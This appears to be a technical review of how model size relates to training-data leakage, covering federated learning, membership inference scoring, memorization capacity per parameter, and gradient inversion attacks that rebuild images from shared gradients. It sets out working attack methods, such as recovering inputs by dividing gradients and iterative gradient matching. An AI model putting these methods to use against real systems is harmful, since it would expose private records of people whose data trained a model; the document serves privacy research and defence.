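# Model Size and Training-Data Leakage: Gradient Inversion, Membership Inference, Extraction and Covert Channels

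## What an attacker can see, and what counts as a larger model

Training-data leakage is the escape of information about the examples used to train a machine-learning model, such as photographs, medical records, private messages or copyrighted books. The information can leak from the finished model, or earlier, from the messages that computers exchange while they train a model together. The largest published models now have trillions of parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Whether a larger model leaks more depends partly on what the attacker can see and partly on what "larger" means, since people use the word in at least three ways.

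### How a model trains

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An image classifier takes a picture and outputs a probability for each possible label. A language model takes text and outputs a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss measures how far the output is from the right answer on a known example. It is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer, so a probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of about 4.6.

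The gradient is a list of changes, one per parameter, that would reduce the loss fastest. In one training step the computer takes a small batch of examples, works out the gradient on them, and moves every parameter a little:

θ_new = θ − η · Σ ∇ℓ(x, y)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, ℓ(x, y) for the loss on input x with correct answer y, and η for the learning rate, a small constant. The sum runs over the batch. The formula subtracts ∇ℓ because it points in the direction in which the loss rises. This step matters for privacy for two reasons. First, the gradient depends directly on the examples in the batch and has one entry per parameter, so a few sentences of private text can produce a list of a billion numbers. Second, repeated steps lower the loss on the training examples in particular, which leaves a trace in the finished model.

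Modern networks stack their parameters in layers. Depth is the number of layers. Width, or hidden dimension (d), is the length of the vector that represents one token or input inside a layer. For the Transformer, the design behind most language models, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) approximates the parameter count as 12 × layers × d², excluding the table that converts tokens to vectors. Doubling the depth therefore doubles this count, and doubling the width quadruples it.

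Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict the next token over trillions of tokens, mostly from the internet. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set, such as example answers written by people or a company's own documents. LoRA is a popular, more efficient form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, so even a very large model may have only a few million parameters in training.

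### One round of federated learning

Hospitals or phone owners may want a shared model without handing over their data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning for such cases. The simplest version, FedSGD, runs in rounds:

1. A central server picks some of the participating devices, the clients, and sends them the current weights w.
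2. Each client k computes g_k, the average gradient over its own n_k examples.
3. The client sends back g_k and keeps the examples.
4. The server averages the gradients, giving more weight to clients with more data, and takes one step: w ← w − η · Σ (n_k/n) · g_k, where n is the number of examples across all the clients in the round.

In the more common variant, FedAvg, each client takes several training steps before returning its updated weights, which the server averages. Attack research often assumes FedSGD, as *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026) does. FedSGD is easier to attack because the server receives the gradient of a single batch.

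McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. The first claim is a theorem, but the second is an expectation, to which they gave an exception in a footnote. If the model has a separate input for each word in the vocabulary, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. They thought dense networks would be harder to attack.

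### Four positions for an attacker

Someone who sees the gradients, most obviously the federated server, can try gradient inversion, which means reconstructing the training inputs from the gradients computed on them. Most work assumes that the server is honest-but-curious. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) defines such a server as one that may store and analyse each user's update, but may not change the model's design or send out weights other than those actually learned. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an honest-but-curious server as the assumption behind most deployed federated systems.

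An outsider who can only query the finished model, through a chatbot or a paid interface, can attempt membership inference (deciding whether a given record was in the training set) or extraction (getting the model to output training text). Membership inference can expose private information even though the attacker must already have the record. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) point out that if a model was trained on the records of patients with a particular disease, knowing that someone's record was in the training set can reveal that they have the disease.

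An attacker who downloads an open-weight model or steals a closed one can run the same attacks as an outsider and can also use the weights to compute exact losses and gradients on any text. Early experiments found that having the weights added almost nothing to membership inference, and Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019) offered a proof that the best possible attack needs only queries. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, showed that this proof assumes the chance of ending up with a given set of weights depends only on the training loss, which is not true of ordinary batch-by-batch training. Under their more realistic account of training, the best possible attack does need the weights. Their attack beat earlier ones, though only in simple settings.

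The most powerful attacker supplies the weights or code that the victim uses for training. A malicious server can plant weights that copy individual inputs into the clients' updates, and a dishonest supplier of training software can hide data inside a model that its owner will later release, turning the finished weights into a covert channel. The taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST (2025) lists "model control" and "source code control" as separate capabilities, though its discussion of privacy covers only models already in use. The attacker also needs a way to retrieve the data, such as seeing the updates or obtaining the finished model, and risks discovery if someone audits the model. *TIGER* (2026), which studies honest-but-curious servers, grants that a malicious server can extract far more but notes that clients may detect it if they can perform such an audit.

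### Three meanings of "larger"

A model can be larger because it is wider, has more parameters in total, or has more parameters relative to the amount of training data. The third is usually measured in tokens per parameter, the number of training tokens divided by the number of parameters, so a low figure means the model is large for its data. The table gives all three measures for models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, with model shapes taken from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The token ratios for Llama come from the research group Epoch AI, and those for DeepSeek come from dividing training tokens by parameters.

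| Model | Width | Layers | Total parameters | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 80 | 70 billion | 214 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 126 | 405 billion | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4,096 | 43 | 284 billion | 113 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7,168 | 61 | 1.6 trillion | 21 |

The largest model here by total parameter count is narrower than the smallest. Llama 3 405B has a quarter of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameters but more than twice its width. This is because DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains 384 alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and routes each token through only six of them, plus one that all tokens share. Kaplan's formula would give a conventional model of the same depth and width about 38 billion parameters. Nearly all of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's other parameters are in the experts, and adding experts doesn't change the width. Hugging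 Face's *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters for a newer Chinese model with the same width, 7,168.

Even among conventional models, those with similar parameter counts can have very different widths. Kaplan and colleagues compared a network of 6 layers and width 4,288 with one of 48 layers and width 1,600. By their formula, these have about 1.3 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their losses were within 3% of each other. An engineer who cares about performance can treat them as the same size, but they differ greatly for someone analysing the gradient of a single layer, because width fixes the dimensions of that layer's matrices and adding layers elsewhere does not change them.

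Size relative to training data depends on which parameters are counted. Chinchilla, a 2022 model that set the standard recipe for a time, used 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that training data per *active* parameter (one that a given token passes through) in open-weight models has grown 3.1 times a year since 2022. Kimi K2, an earlier model in the Kimi series, has 15.5 training tokens per parameter if all parameters are counted and 484 if only active ones are, so it looks as if it had either too little data for its size or a great deal. The right count depends partly on how much a parameter can store, which is the subject of the next section.

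A result about one kind of size therefore need not hold for another. *Parameters or Privacy* (Tan, Mason and colleagues, 2022) proved that membership inference gets easier as parameters increase, but only for linear regression on Gaussian data in the overparameterized case, where the model has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly. Today's language models train on many more tokens than they have parameters, so the theorem does not cover them. Parameter count alone does not determine privacy in smaller networks either. *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization* (2022) found that a wider network with the right regularization (restraints on training that discourage overfitting) can be more private than a narrow one at equal accuracy.

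Experiments seldom separate parameter count, width and tokens per parameter. For example, the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 were both trained on 2 trillion tokens. The larger model is also wider, and it had 29 training tokens per parameter, compared with 286 for the smaller one. If the larger model leaked more, we could not tell from this comparison alone which difference was responsible.

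### How researchers score an attack

A membership inference attack scores each record by how likely it is to be a member, meaning that it was in the training data, and labels every record above some threshold a member. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack labels as members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it labels as members. Lowering the threshold raises both. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

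Take four members (M) and four non-members (N), ranked by two imaginary attacks from most to least suspicious:

| Attack | Ranking | AUC | TPR at 0% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | N M M M M N N N | 0.75 | 0% |
| Second | M M N N N N M M | 0.50 | 50% |

There are 16 member/non-member pairs. In the first ranking, each member beats three non-members, which makes 12 of 16, or 0.75. In the second, two members beat all four non-members and two beat none, which makes 8 of 16, or 0.5, the same as random guessing. Yet the second attack can identify half the members with no false positives. The first ranks a non-member above every member, so it cannot identify any member without a false positive.

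Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, made this argument against average scores and changed how the field reports results. Suppose an attack identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. Its accuracy is only 50.05%, but in a database of a million patients it exposes a thousand of them. An attack that is right 50.05% of the time on every user has the same average accuracy but is useless.

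They also showed the opposite failure on a real model, an image classifier trained on 25,000 small photographs, with another 25,000 held back. The simplest attack, which labels the records with the lowest loss as members, was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where it should have been most accurate, it was right only 48% of the time. Its advantage over chance came entirely from recognising non-members. At an FPR of 0.1%, which here allows 25 false positives, its TPR was zero, while random guessing would have had a TPR of 0.1%. More recently, *ImpMIA* (2025) compared two attacks with the same AUC of about 0.81 and found that one recovered far more members at very low FPR. For these reasons, TPR at a fixed low FPR deserves more weight than AUC wherever a study reports both.

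Reconstruction attacks are judged by how closely the recovered data resembles the original. For text, the common measure is ROUGE, a family of scores for overlapping words. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. If the original is "the patient takes insulin daily" and the attacker recovers "the patient takes aspirin daily", ROUGE-1 is still 0.8 and ROUGE-2 is 0.5, even though the drug name, the one word that mattered, is wrong.

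The usual measure of how closely a reconstructed image matches the original is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. With pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals 10 × log₁₀(1 / mean squared error), so a mean squared error of 0.01 gives 20 dB and 0.001 gives 30 dB. A higher PSNR means the image is closer pixel by pixel, but not necessarily more recognisable. When Geiping and colleagues attacked one network before and after training, the average PSNR fell from 19.8 dB to 14.0 dB, yet the images reconstructed from the trained network looked better.

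The extraction rate is the share of tested training passages that a model reproduces when prompted with the text before them. If a researcher tests 1,000 passages and the model continues 10 of them word for word, the rate is 1%. The rate depends on the length of the prompt, the length of the continuation that must match, and the number of attempts, so rates from different studies are rarely comparable. A low rate can still amount to a lot of text, since 0.1% of a billion passages is a million passages. A rate of zero on a random sample of 1,000 doesn't rule out a few passages elsewhere that the model would reproduce in full.

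## How much training data a model's parameters can hold

An attacker can recover from a finished model only information that the model has stored, so the capacity of its parameters limits how much training data can leak from it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter for small models built like GPT-2. An earlier estimate was about 2 bits. At either rate, a model's total capacity is small compared with the amount of text in a modern training set, but we can't tell from these estimates which parts of the text a model keeps.

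### Memorization as compression

A model that can predict a text can also compress it. If a language model assigns a text the probability p, a standard coding method can use the model to encode the text in about −log₂ p bits, so more predictable texts take fewer bits. If using the model reduces the number of bits needed to encode a passage, the model must contain information about that passage.

That information need not have come from the passage itself. A model that knows English can shorten almost any English sentence, including ones it has never seen. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the trained model M with a reference model R, which represents the general patterns in the data. Writing H(x) for the length in bits of the shortest description of an example x, and H(x | M) for the shortest description available to someone who has M, they define:

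- Total memorization = H(x) − H(x | M)
- Unintended memorization = H(x | R) − H(x | R, M)
- Generalization = total memorization − unintended memorization

No one can compute the length of the shortest possible description, so in practice researchers approximate it with −log₂ p, where p is the probability a model assigns to the data. When both the trained model and the reference model are available, the description length is the shorter of their two code lengths. Unintended memorization is then the number of bits by which the trained model's code is shorter than the reference model's, or zero if it isn't shorter.

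Suppose a sentence containing a four-digit PIN takes 400 bits as plain text. The reference model can predict English but not the PIN, so it encodes the sentence in 60 bits, about 13 of them for the PIN. The trained model, which was trained on the sentence, encodes it in 48. Total memorization is 352 bits, of which 12 are unintended memorization and 340 are generalization. This split depends on the quality of the reference model, because a weak one would fail to predict text that follows from general patterns, and the formula would count that text as unintended memorization.

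### A ceiling of 3.6 bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training models on random strings, which have no patterns to generalize from. Each string had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits of information and each string carried 704. Since one string doesn't help predict another, a model that can encode a string in fewer than 704 bits must have stored the difference.

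Researchers trained GPT-style models of about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on datasets of increasing size. The models stored nearly all of a small dataset. As the dataset grew, the total number of stored bits rose, then levelled off at a value proportional to the number of parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters would reach its limit at about 5,100 strings, and training it on ten times as many would not raise the total.

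Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision did not store data.

These figures depend on the training used, and better training could raise them somewhat. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the experiment on a model with 2.2 million parameters. The model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000, by which point doubling the number of steps added only a few percent. The ceiling applies only to learning, and someone who deliberately writes data into the weights can store more.

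### From memorization to generalization

Morris and colleagues then trained models on web text, with duplicates removed and each example cut to 64 tokens. They used a model trained on the whole collection as a reference. On small subsets, the models again memorized until they reached capacity. As the dataset grew further, unintended memorization fell and the models increasingly generalized instead. The researchers suggest that a model without room to store every example separately has to rely on information that many examples share.

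The change also showed up as double descent, in which error on unseen data falls, rises and then falls again as the model or dataset grows. Here the second fall began when the information in the dataset exceeded the model's capacity.

A model's size relative to its training data matters more than its size alone. Adding parameters without adding data moves a model back towards memorizing individual examples, and adding only data has the opposite effect. A large model trained on a lot of text may therefore hold less about the average example than a small model trained on very little.

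### Why another estimate is 2 bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a model can hold. They generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, among other details. They knew the possible values of each attribute, so they could calculate exactly how much information the biographies contained. A city chosen at random from 200 carries 7.6 bits, and all of a person's attributes together carry about 48 bits, plus a few for the name. GPT-2-style models of many depths and widths stored about 2 bits of this information per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when they saw it 100 times.

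The two estimates differ largely because they count different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and attributes, so anything else a model remembers about a biography is left out of the total. The estimate from random strings counts every token. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) scored the same biography-trained models both ways. In models trained at 16-bit precision, a method based on Morris's gave results 1.55 to 2.13 times as high as Allen-Zhu and Li's. The original estimates, 3.6 and 2 bits per parameter, differ by a factor of 1.8, which is within that range. Paudel and Sheshappanavar conclude that the extra bits are information about individual people outside the scored attributes, but they have not identified what it is.

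Longer training does not seem to close the gap. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small models on each fact up to 40,000 times and tuned the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier studies had. For each of their six largest datasets, the smallest model that answered every question correctly held between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter. Requiring perfect recall also lowers the figure, because an overloaded model can store more in total while getting some items wrong.

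Basareh and colleagues' results are compatible with a roughly fixed number of bits per parameter, although they present them as evidence that capacity grows exponentially with width. A single-layer model needed a width of only 19 to learn 49,920 facts, compared with about 3 for 45 facts. But they gave every person or thing in the data its own token, so the table that converts tokens to vectors grew with the dataset, and at the largest size it contained 99% of the parameters. The model appears to hold 152 bits per parameter if the table is left out of the count, but only 2.18 if it is included. When the researchers kept the number of facts at 9,216 and shrank the vocabulary, the necessary width rose from 6 to as much as 46. The results therefore do not show that a slightly wider model can hold vastly more data.

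*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of undisclosed models from the knowledge they contain, combines the two earlier figures into a range of 2 to 4 bits. For leakage, the higher figure is safer to use because private or copyrighted text includes much more than neatly structured facts.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the total parameter count is a much better guide to storage capacity than the number of parameters active for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested models with 32 experts that used only 8.8% of their parameters for each token, and found that conventional models held only 1.3 times as much per parameter. They also found that compressing a trained model's weights to 8 bits each did not reduce its capacity, so this common way of cutting the cost of running a model does not protect privacy. Compressing the weights to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per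 parameter.

### Gigabytes of capacity, terabytes of text

The smallest model in the original Llama 3 family has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. The model can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, at 3.6 bits per parameter. Its training text would fill about 60 terabytes at roughly four characters per token. Even if a good language model could compress that text to 3 bits per token, the text would still take up more than 5 terabytes, over a thousand times the model's capacity.

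More generally, the room available per training token is the number of bits per parameter divided by the number of tokens per parameter:

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | Bits per training token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1,875 | 3.6 GB | 0.002 |
| Llama 3 70B | 214 | 32 GB | 0.017 |
| Llama 3 405B | 39 | 182 GB | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21 | 720 GB | 0.17 |

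The largest Llama has nearly fifty times as much capacity per training token as the smallest, but still far too little to store its training data in full. If the 1.3-fold penalty for mixture-of-experts models applies to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its figure falls to 0.13. These figures are upper limits, and unintended memorization should be lower because models also use their capacity for general patterns. The figures are also extrapolated, since the largest model in the random-string experiment had 20 million parameters and the smallest model in the table has 400 times as many.

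### Why the average does not protect a particular record

A model that can store an average of 0.002 bits per token can still store some records in full, because it doesn't have to store the same amount of every token. A random 16-digit number contains about 53 bits, so 3.6 gigabytes has room for more than 500 million of them. The capacity limit prevents the model from storing all of its training data, but it doesn't determine which records the model stores.

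A model stores more of a string that is repeated in its training data. Tan, Du and Feng hid random eight-digit identifiers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, in the data for fine-tuning a small language model, and trained on the data three times. The model stored an average of 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared once in the data, 18.9 bits if it appeared four times and 23.8 bits if it appeared sixteen times. When they instead used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers, the model stored none of the identifiers because it never produced one by chance.

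Repetition matters even more when records must share a model's limited capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much junk text. This cut capacity by a factor of 20 for facts that appeared 100 times in training, but by a factor of only 1.3 for facts that appeared 1,000 times. A model trained on a large web dataset probably retains little about most facts that appear only a few times.

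Some rare records are exceptions. When Morris and colleagues ranked text examples by unintended memorization, those with the rarest words tended to rank highest. One string of Japanese words in a mostly English dataset ranked third out of about 260,000 examples, and the model could reproduce all of it from a single token. General patterns don't help much in predicting such a string, so a model can greatly reduce its loss by storing it. An unusual name or a passage in a minority language may be at more risk than the average suggests.

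*Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simple, repetitive text is the easiest to memorize, using open models whose training data is public. The team gave each model 100 tokens of a training passage and counted how many single-token edits it would take to turn the model's next 50 tokens into the real ones. For individual passages, compressibility predicted the edit count only roughly, with a correlation of about 0.6. The team also pooled all the passages that needed the same number of edits and calculated each pool's entropy, which is higher when the tokens are more varied and evenly spread. Across pools, the correlation between entropy and edit count was between 0.92 and 0.97 in the four models the paper highlights, and pools with lower entropy needed fewer edits. In one model, the passages it reproduced perfectly together contained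 only about a thousand distinct tokens.

Part of that relationship may come from pool size, since models reproduce few passages perfectly and a small pool contains fewer distinct tokens. Huang and colleagues also caution that their method cannot predict how well a model has memorized an individual passage. Still, their finding is compatible with the Japanese example. A repetitive passage is easy to reproduce because it takes few bits to store. A passage of rare words takes many bits, so a model that stores it has memorized more.

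The capacity limit offers the least protection in fine-tuning, where the dataset may be small enough to fit in the trained parameters. Tan, Du and Feng found that LoRA's added matrices, which people often share on their own as an "adapter", can store 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter. A typical adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 40 million parameters, so at 2 bits each it can store 80 million bits. If a company fine-tunes such a model on 10 million tokens of internal documents that compress to 3 bits per token, the documents contain 30 million bits, less than half of what the adapter can store.

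## Rebuilding images from shared gradients

The storage limit on a finished model does not apply to a gradient, because a client computes the gradient directly from the examples in its current batch. In the simplest case, an honest-but-curious server can recover every pixel of an image by dividing one part of the gradient by another. For most image models, the server must instead search for an image that would produce the same gradient. In experiments from 2020, this search worked better on wider networks. More recent tests found that the search mostly fails on modern image models, and that a model's design affects the result more than its size does.

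### Recovering one input by division

In a fully connected layer, each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the layer's inputs and adds a constant called a bias. For neuron j:

z_j = W_j1 · x_1 + W_j2 · x_2 + … + b_j

Let δ_j be the rate at which the loss changes as z_j changes. Raising the weight W_jk by a tiny amount raises z_j by x_k times that amount, while raising the bias raises z_j by the amount itself. The gradient entries are therefore:

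- ∂ℓ/∂W_jk = δ_j · x_k
- ∂ℓ/∂b_j = δ_j

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x_k. The attacker doesn't need to know the label or anything about the rest of the network.

For an image of three pixels, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), and a neuron with δ = 0.3, the client sends weight gradients of (0.06, 0.15, 0.27) and a bias gradient of 0.3. Dividing each weight gradient by the bias gradient returns the image exactly.

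Geiping and colleagues proved that this works for a fully connected layer anywhere in a network, as long as at least one δ is not zero. If that layer is the first, the recovered input is the image itself. But most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and have a fully connected layer only at the end. There the division gives the network's internal summary of the image, which the attacker still has to turn back into pixels.

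When there is only one input, the layer's width doesn't affect the division, because every neuron gives the same answer and one is enough.

### How a batch spoils the division

Clients usually average the gradient over several examples, so the division returns a mixture of them. Suppose the batch contains a second image, (0.8, 0.1, 0.3), for which the same neuron has δ = 0.1. The averaged weight gradients are (0.07, 0.08, 0.15) and the averaged bias gradient is 0.2, so the division gives (0.35, 0.40, 0.75). This is three quarters of the first image plus one quarter of the second. If the second image's δ were −0.2, the division would give (−1.0, 1.3, 2.1), which is three times the first image minus twice the second and not a valid image.

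*Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) shows that the result is always a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights add up to one, though some may be negative. Each neuron mixes the inputs in different proportions, so a wider layer gives the attacker more mixtures from which to separate the same images.

Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which turns negative values of z into zero, so an image that gives a neuron a negative z contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one image in the batch activates a neuron, the division returns that image exactly, without mixing in the others.

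*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* extends this trick to recover much of a batch. Once the server has one image, it uses the model to calculate that image's share of the gradient and subtracts it. Some neurons that two images had activated now have only one image left, so the server can repeat the process. To tell real images from mixtures, it checks whether each candidate would produce the observed bias gradients. On an untrained network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, the attack recovered 99.7% of the photographs in batches of 64, 94.7% in batches of 128 and 17.5% in batches of 256. On handwritten digits, it recovered 48% in batches of 64 and under 2% in batches of 128.

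Each neuron can yield at most one image, so a batch can't be recovered in full from a layer with fewer neurons than images. In practice the attack needs many more neurons than images. In one test with 1,024 neurons and 256 photographs, it recovered only 61. It recovered unusual images first, such as very dark photographs, because they activated neurons that few other images did. The attack also requires the network to start with a fully connected layer, which few image classifiers do.

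### Gradient matching

In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han introduced a more general attack. The server knows the model and can calculate the gradient of any image it likes, so it can adjust a made-up image until its gradient matches the client's:

1. Start with a dummy image of random noise.
2. Calculate the gradient that the model would produce on it.
3. Measure the distance between this gradient and the one the client sent.
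4. Work out how changing each pixel would affect the distance, and change the pixels to reduce it.
5. Repeat, usually thousands of times.

Zhu and colleagues measured the distance as the sum of squared differences and searched for the label along with the image. Their method worked for batches of up to eight small images on small, untrained networks with smooth activation functions. A follow-up removed the search for the label, because with the usual loss function and a single image, the attacker can read the label from the signs of the last layer's gradient.

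Geiping and colleagues adapted the attack to deeper networks and larger images. Their version looks for the image x, with pixel values between 0 and 1, that minimises

1 − ⟨g(x), g*⟩ / (‖g(x)‖ · ‖g*‖) + α · TV(x)

Here g(x) is the gradient of the dummy image and g* is the client's gradient. The fraction is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. It ignores the gradient's length, which mostly reflects how well the model already handles the image. TV(x), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. This term is a simple image prior (an assumption about what images look like) that favours smooth images over noise, and α sets its strength.

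On a trained ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network, this attack averaged 20.1 dB. Switching back to squared differences cut the score to 15.1 dB, while dropping the image prior lowered the score by only 0.2 dB. The older method still did much better on the small, untrained network that Zhu and colleagues had designed it for, scoring 46 dB against 18 dB for the newer attack.

Geiping and colleagues also reconstructed recognisable photographs from a trained 152-layer network, although the results varied greatly. Some pictures of fish came out clearly, while one of a black swan revealed almost nothing. When they used the averaged gradient of 100 small images, only a few of the reconstructions were recognisable.

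### More equations for the same pixels

Gradient matching amounts to solving a system of equations. Each parameter supplies one equation, which requires its entry in the dummy gradient to equal its entry in the client's gradient. The unknowns are the pixel values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, so a network with 2.9 million parameters gives about 950 equations per unknown. Adding parameters adds equations but no unknowns, which suggests that larger models should leak more. Enlarging the batch should have the opposite effect because it adds unknowns (100 such images have 307,200).

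However, many of the equations may repeat the same information, especially in convolutional layers. Suppose a filter with a single weight passes over two pixels, x₁ and x₂. The network uses the same weight at both positions, so its gradient is the sum δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂. If both δs are 1 and the gradient is 0.7, the pixels could be (0.2, 0.5), (0.5, 0.2) or many other pairs. A second filter with δs in a different ratio would determine both pixels, but one with the same δs would add no information.

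Chen and Campbell (2022), in *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching*, reconstruct each layer's input in turn, starting from the last layer. The equations for each input come from the layer's weights, its gradient and its already reconstructed output. They measure the risk of leakage by how many independent equations are missing, rather than by the total number of equations. The input to a fully connected layer has a unique solution, but the input to a convolutional layer usually doesn't, and any error carries back into earlier layers. The total number of equations can also make an attack look harder than it is. Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, report that in some layers an attack can succeed with under 5% of the equations that earlier work considered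 necessary.

Inactive neurons are another reason a network can provide less information than its size suggests. Bouros and Liavas added their result about mixtures to gradient matching and attacked networks with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. They scored the results with LPIPS, which measures how different two images look (0 means identical). For batches of 64 small photographs, one version of their attack scored 0.07 on a network whose activation function keeps every neuron at least slightly active. The same attack scored 0.56 on a ReLU network of the same size, where at most ten neurons in the second layer were active, too few to separate 64 images.

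Even when there is only one exact solution, it may be very hard to find. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Gradient Leakage via Inversion Influence Functions*, assume a perfect attacker who always finds the best match, and ask how a small error in the gradient affects the recovered image. If the gradient contains random noise with variance σ², the expected squared error in the image is approximately

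σ² · (1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ + … + 1/λₙ)

Each λ measures how strongly the gradient responds to one kind of change in the image. If σ² is 0.0001, a change with λ = 100 adds 0.000001 to the error, while one with λ = 0.01 adds 0.01, ten thousand times as much. The attacker can hardly recover a feature of the image that the gradient barely responds to, however many equations there are. Adding a parameter could not lower any λ if everything else stayed the same, but in a larger network the responses of all the other parameters' gradients change too.

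A real attacker also has to get from random noise to the solution. The distance between the image's gradient and the client's does not fall steadily along the way, so the search can get stuck at a wrong image whose gradient is closer to the client's than that of any similar image.

### Conflicting results on size

The most direct test of width supports the counting argument. Geiping and colleagues varied the width of a ResNet-18, meaning the number of channels, or filters, in each layer, and tested three widths on ten small images. Going from 16 to 128 channels raised the PSNR from 19 to almost 23 dB, which cut the mean squared error by a factor of about 2.5. The attack's results also became more variable, so the attacker had to run it several times to get this benefit. Depth had little effect.

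This experiment can't separate width from total parameters. Each filter in a convolutional layer spans all the channels of the layer before, so eight times as many channels means about 64 times as many parameters.

By contrast, Usynin, Rueckert and Kaissis (2022), in *Beyond Gradients*, found larger networks harder to invert. They attacked a range of convolutional networks, using a few images of the same class as the victim's to guide the search. A network with 2.9 million parameters was easy to invert, but networks of the older VGG design, the smallest of which had 128.8 million, usually gave poor results. The attack was so sensitive to its starting point that eight short runs tended to work better than one long run.

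Usynin and colleagues suggest that the extra parameters make the search harder. ResNets were less affected, although they too were larger than the easiest network. The team thinks this is because residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, let more information about the image reach the gradient. Both explanations are hypotheses, since the networks differed in many ways besides size and residual connections.

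VGG is also an unusual large network because about 103 million of the smallest version's parameters are in one fully connected layer near the end. If the client sends the gradient of a single image, the server can recover that layer's input by division. Large batches offer these inputs only limited protection. Bouros and Liavas tested an earlier method, the Cocktail Party Attack, on a larger VGG with batches of 256 photographs, and the recovered inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to the real ones. The attacker must still convert the inputs into images, but the gradient of a VGG network exposes more than gradient matching alone would suggest.

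*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) found that gradient matching works less well with more complicated architectures, larger batches, higher resolution and better-trained models. Doubling the resolution weakened the attack more than doubling the batch. This fits the counting argument, since doubling an image's height and width quadruples the number of pixels, while doubling the batch only doubles it.

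These results suggest that widening a network can help an attacker who makes repeated attempts, but that a model with more parameters is not generally easier to invert. None of the experiments varied the ratio of parameters to training data while holding the design fixed.

### Modern image models

The best evidence on current designs comes from *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, first posted in 2025 and since revised. It tested five models on 224-by-224-pixel photographs, under conditions that favoured the attacker. Each batch contained one image, and the attacker knew its label. The researchers chose the most vulnerable of five candidate images and ran the attack 30 times on each model, tuning its settings as they went.

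Only Swin-T leaked anything recognisable, and its reconstruction showed just rough shapes and colours. The reconstructions from SwinV2-T and ConvNeXt-T showed faint traces of the overall colour, while those from MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 were almost entirely noise. With two images in the batch, the attack on Swin-T failed too.

Size does not explain the pattern. Swin-T and its successor SwinV2-T have similar numbers of parameters, but only Swin-T leaked recognisable content. A clearer case is two versions of ResNet-18 with the same depth, width and capacity. One places its normalization layers, which rescale values to keep them in a steady range, before each convolution, and the other places them after. In batches of 16 small images, only the version that normalizes before each convolution leaked recognisable content.

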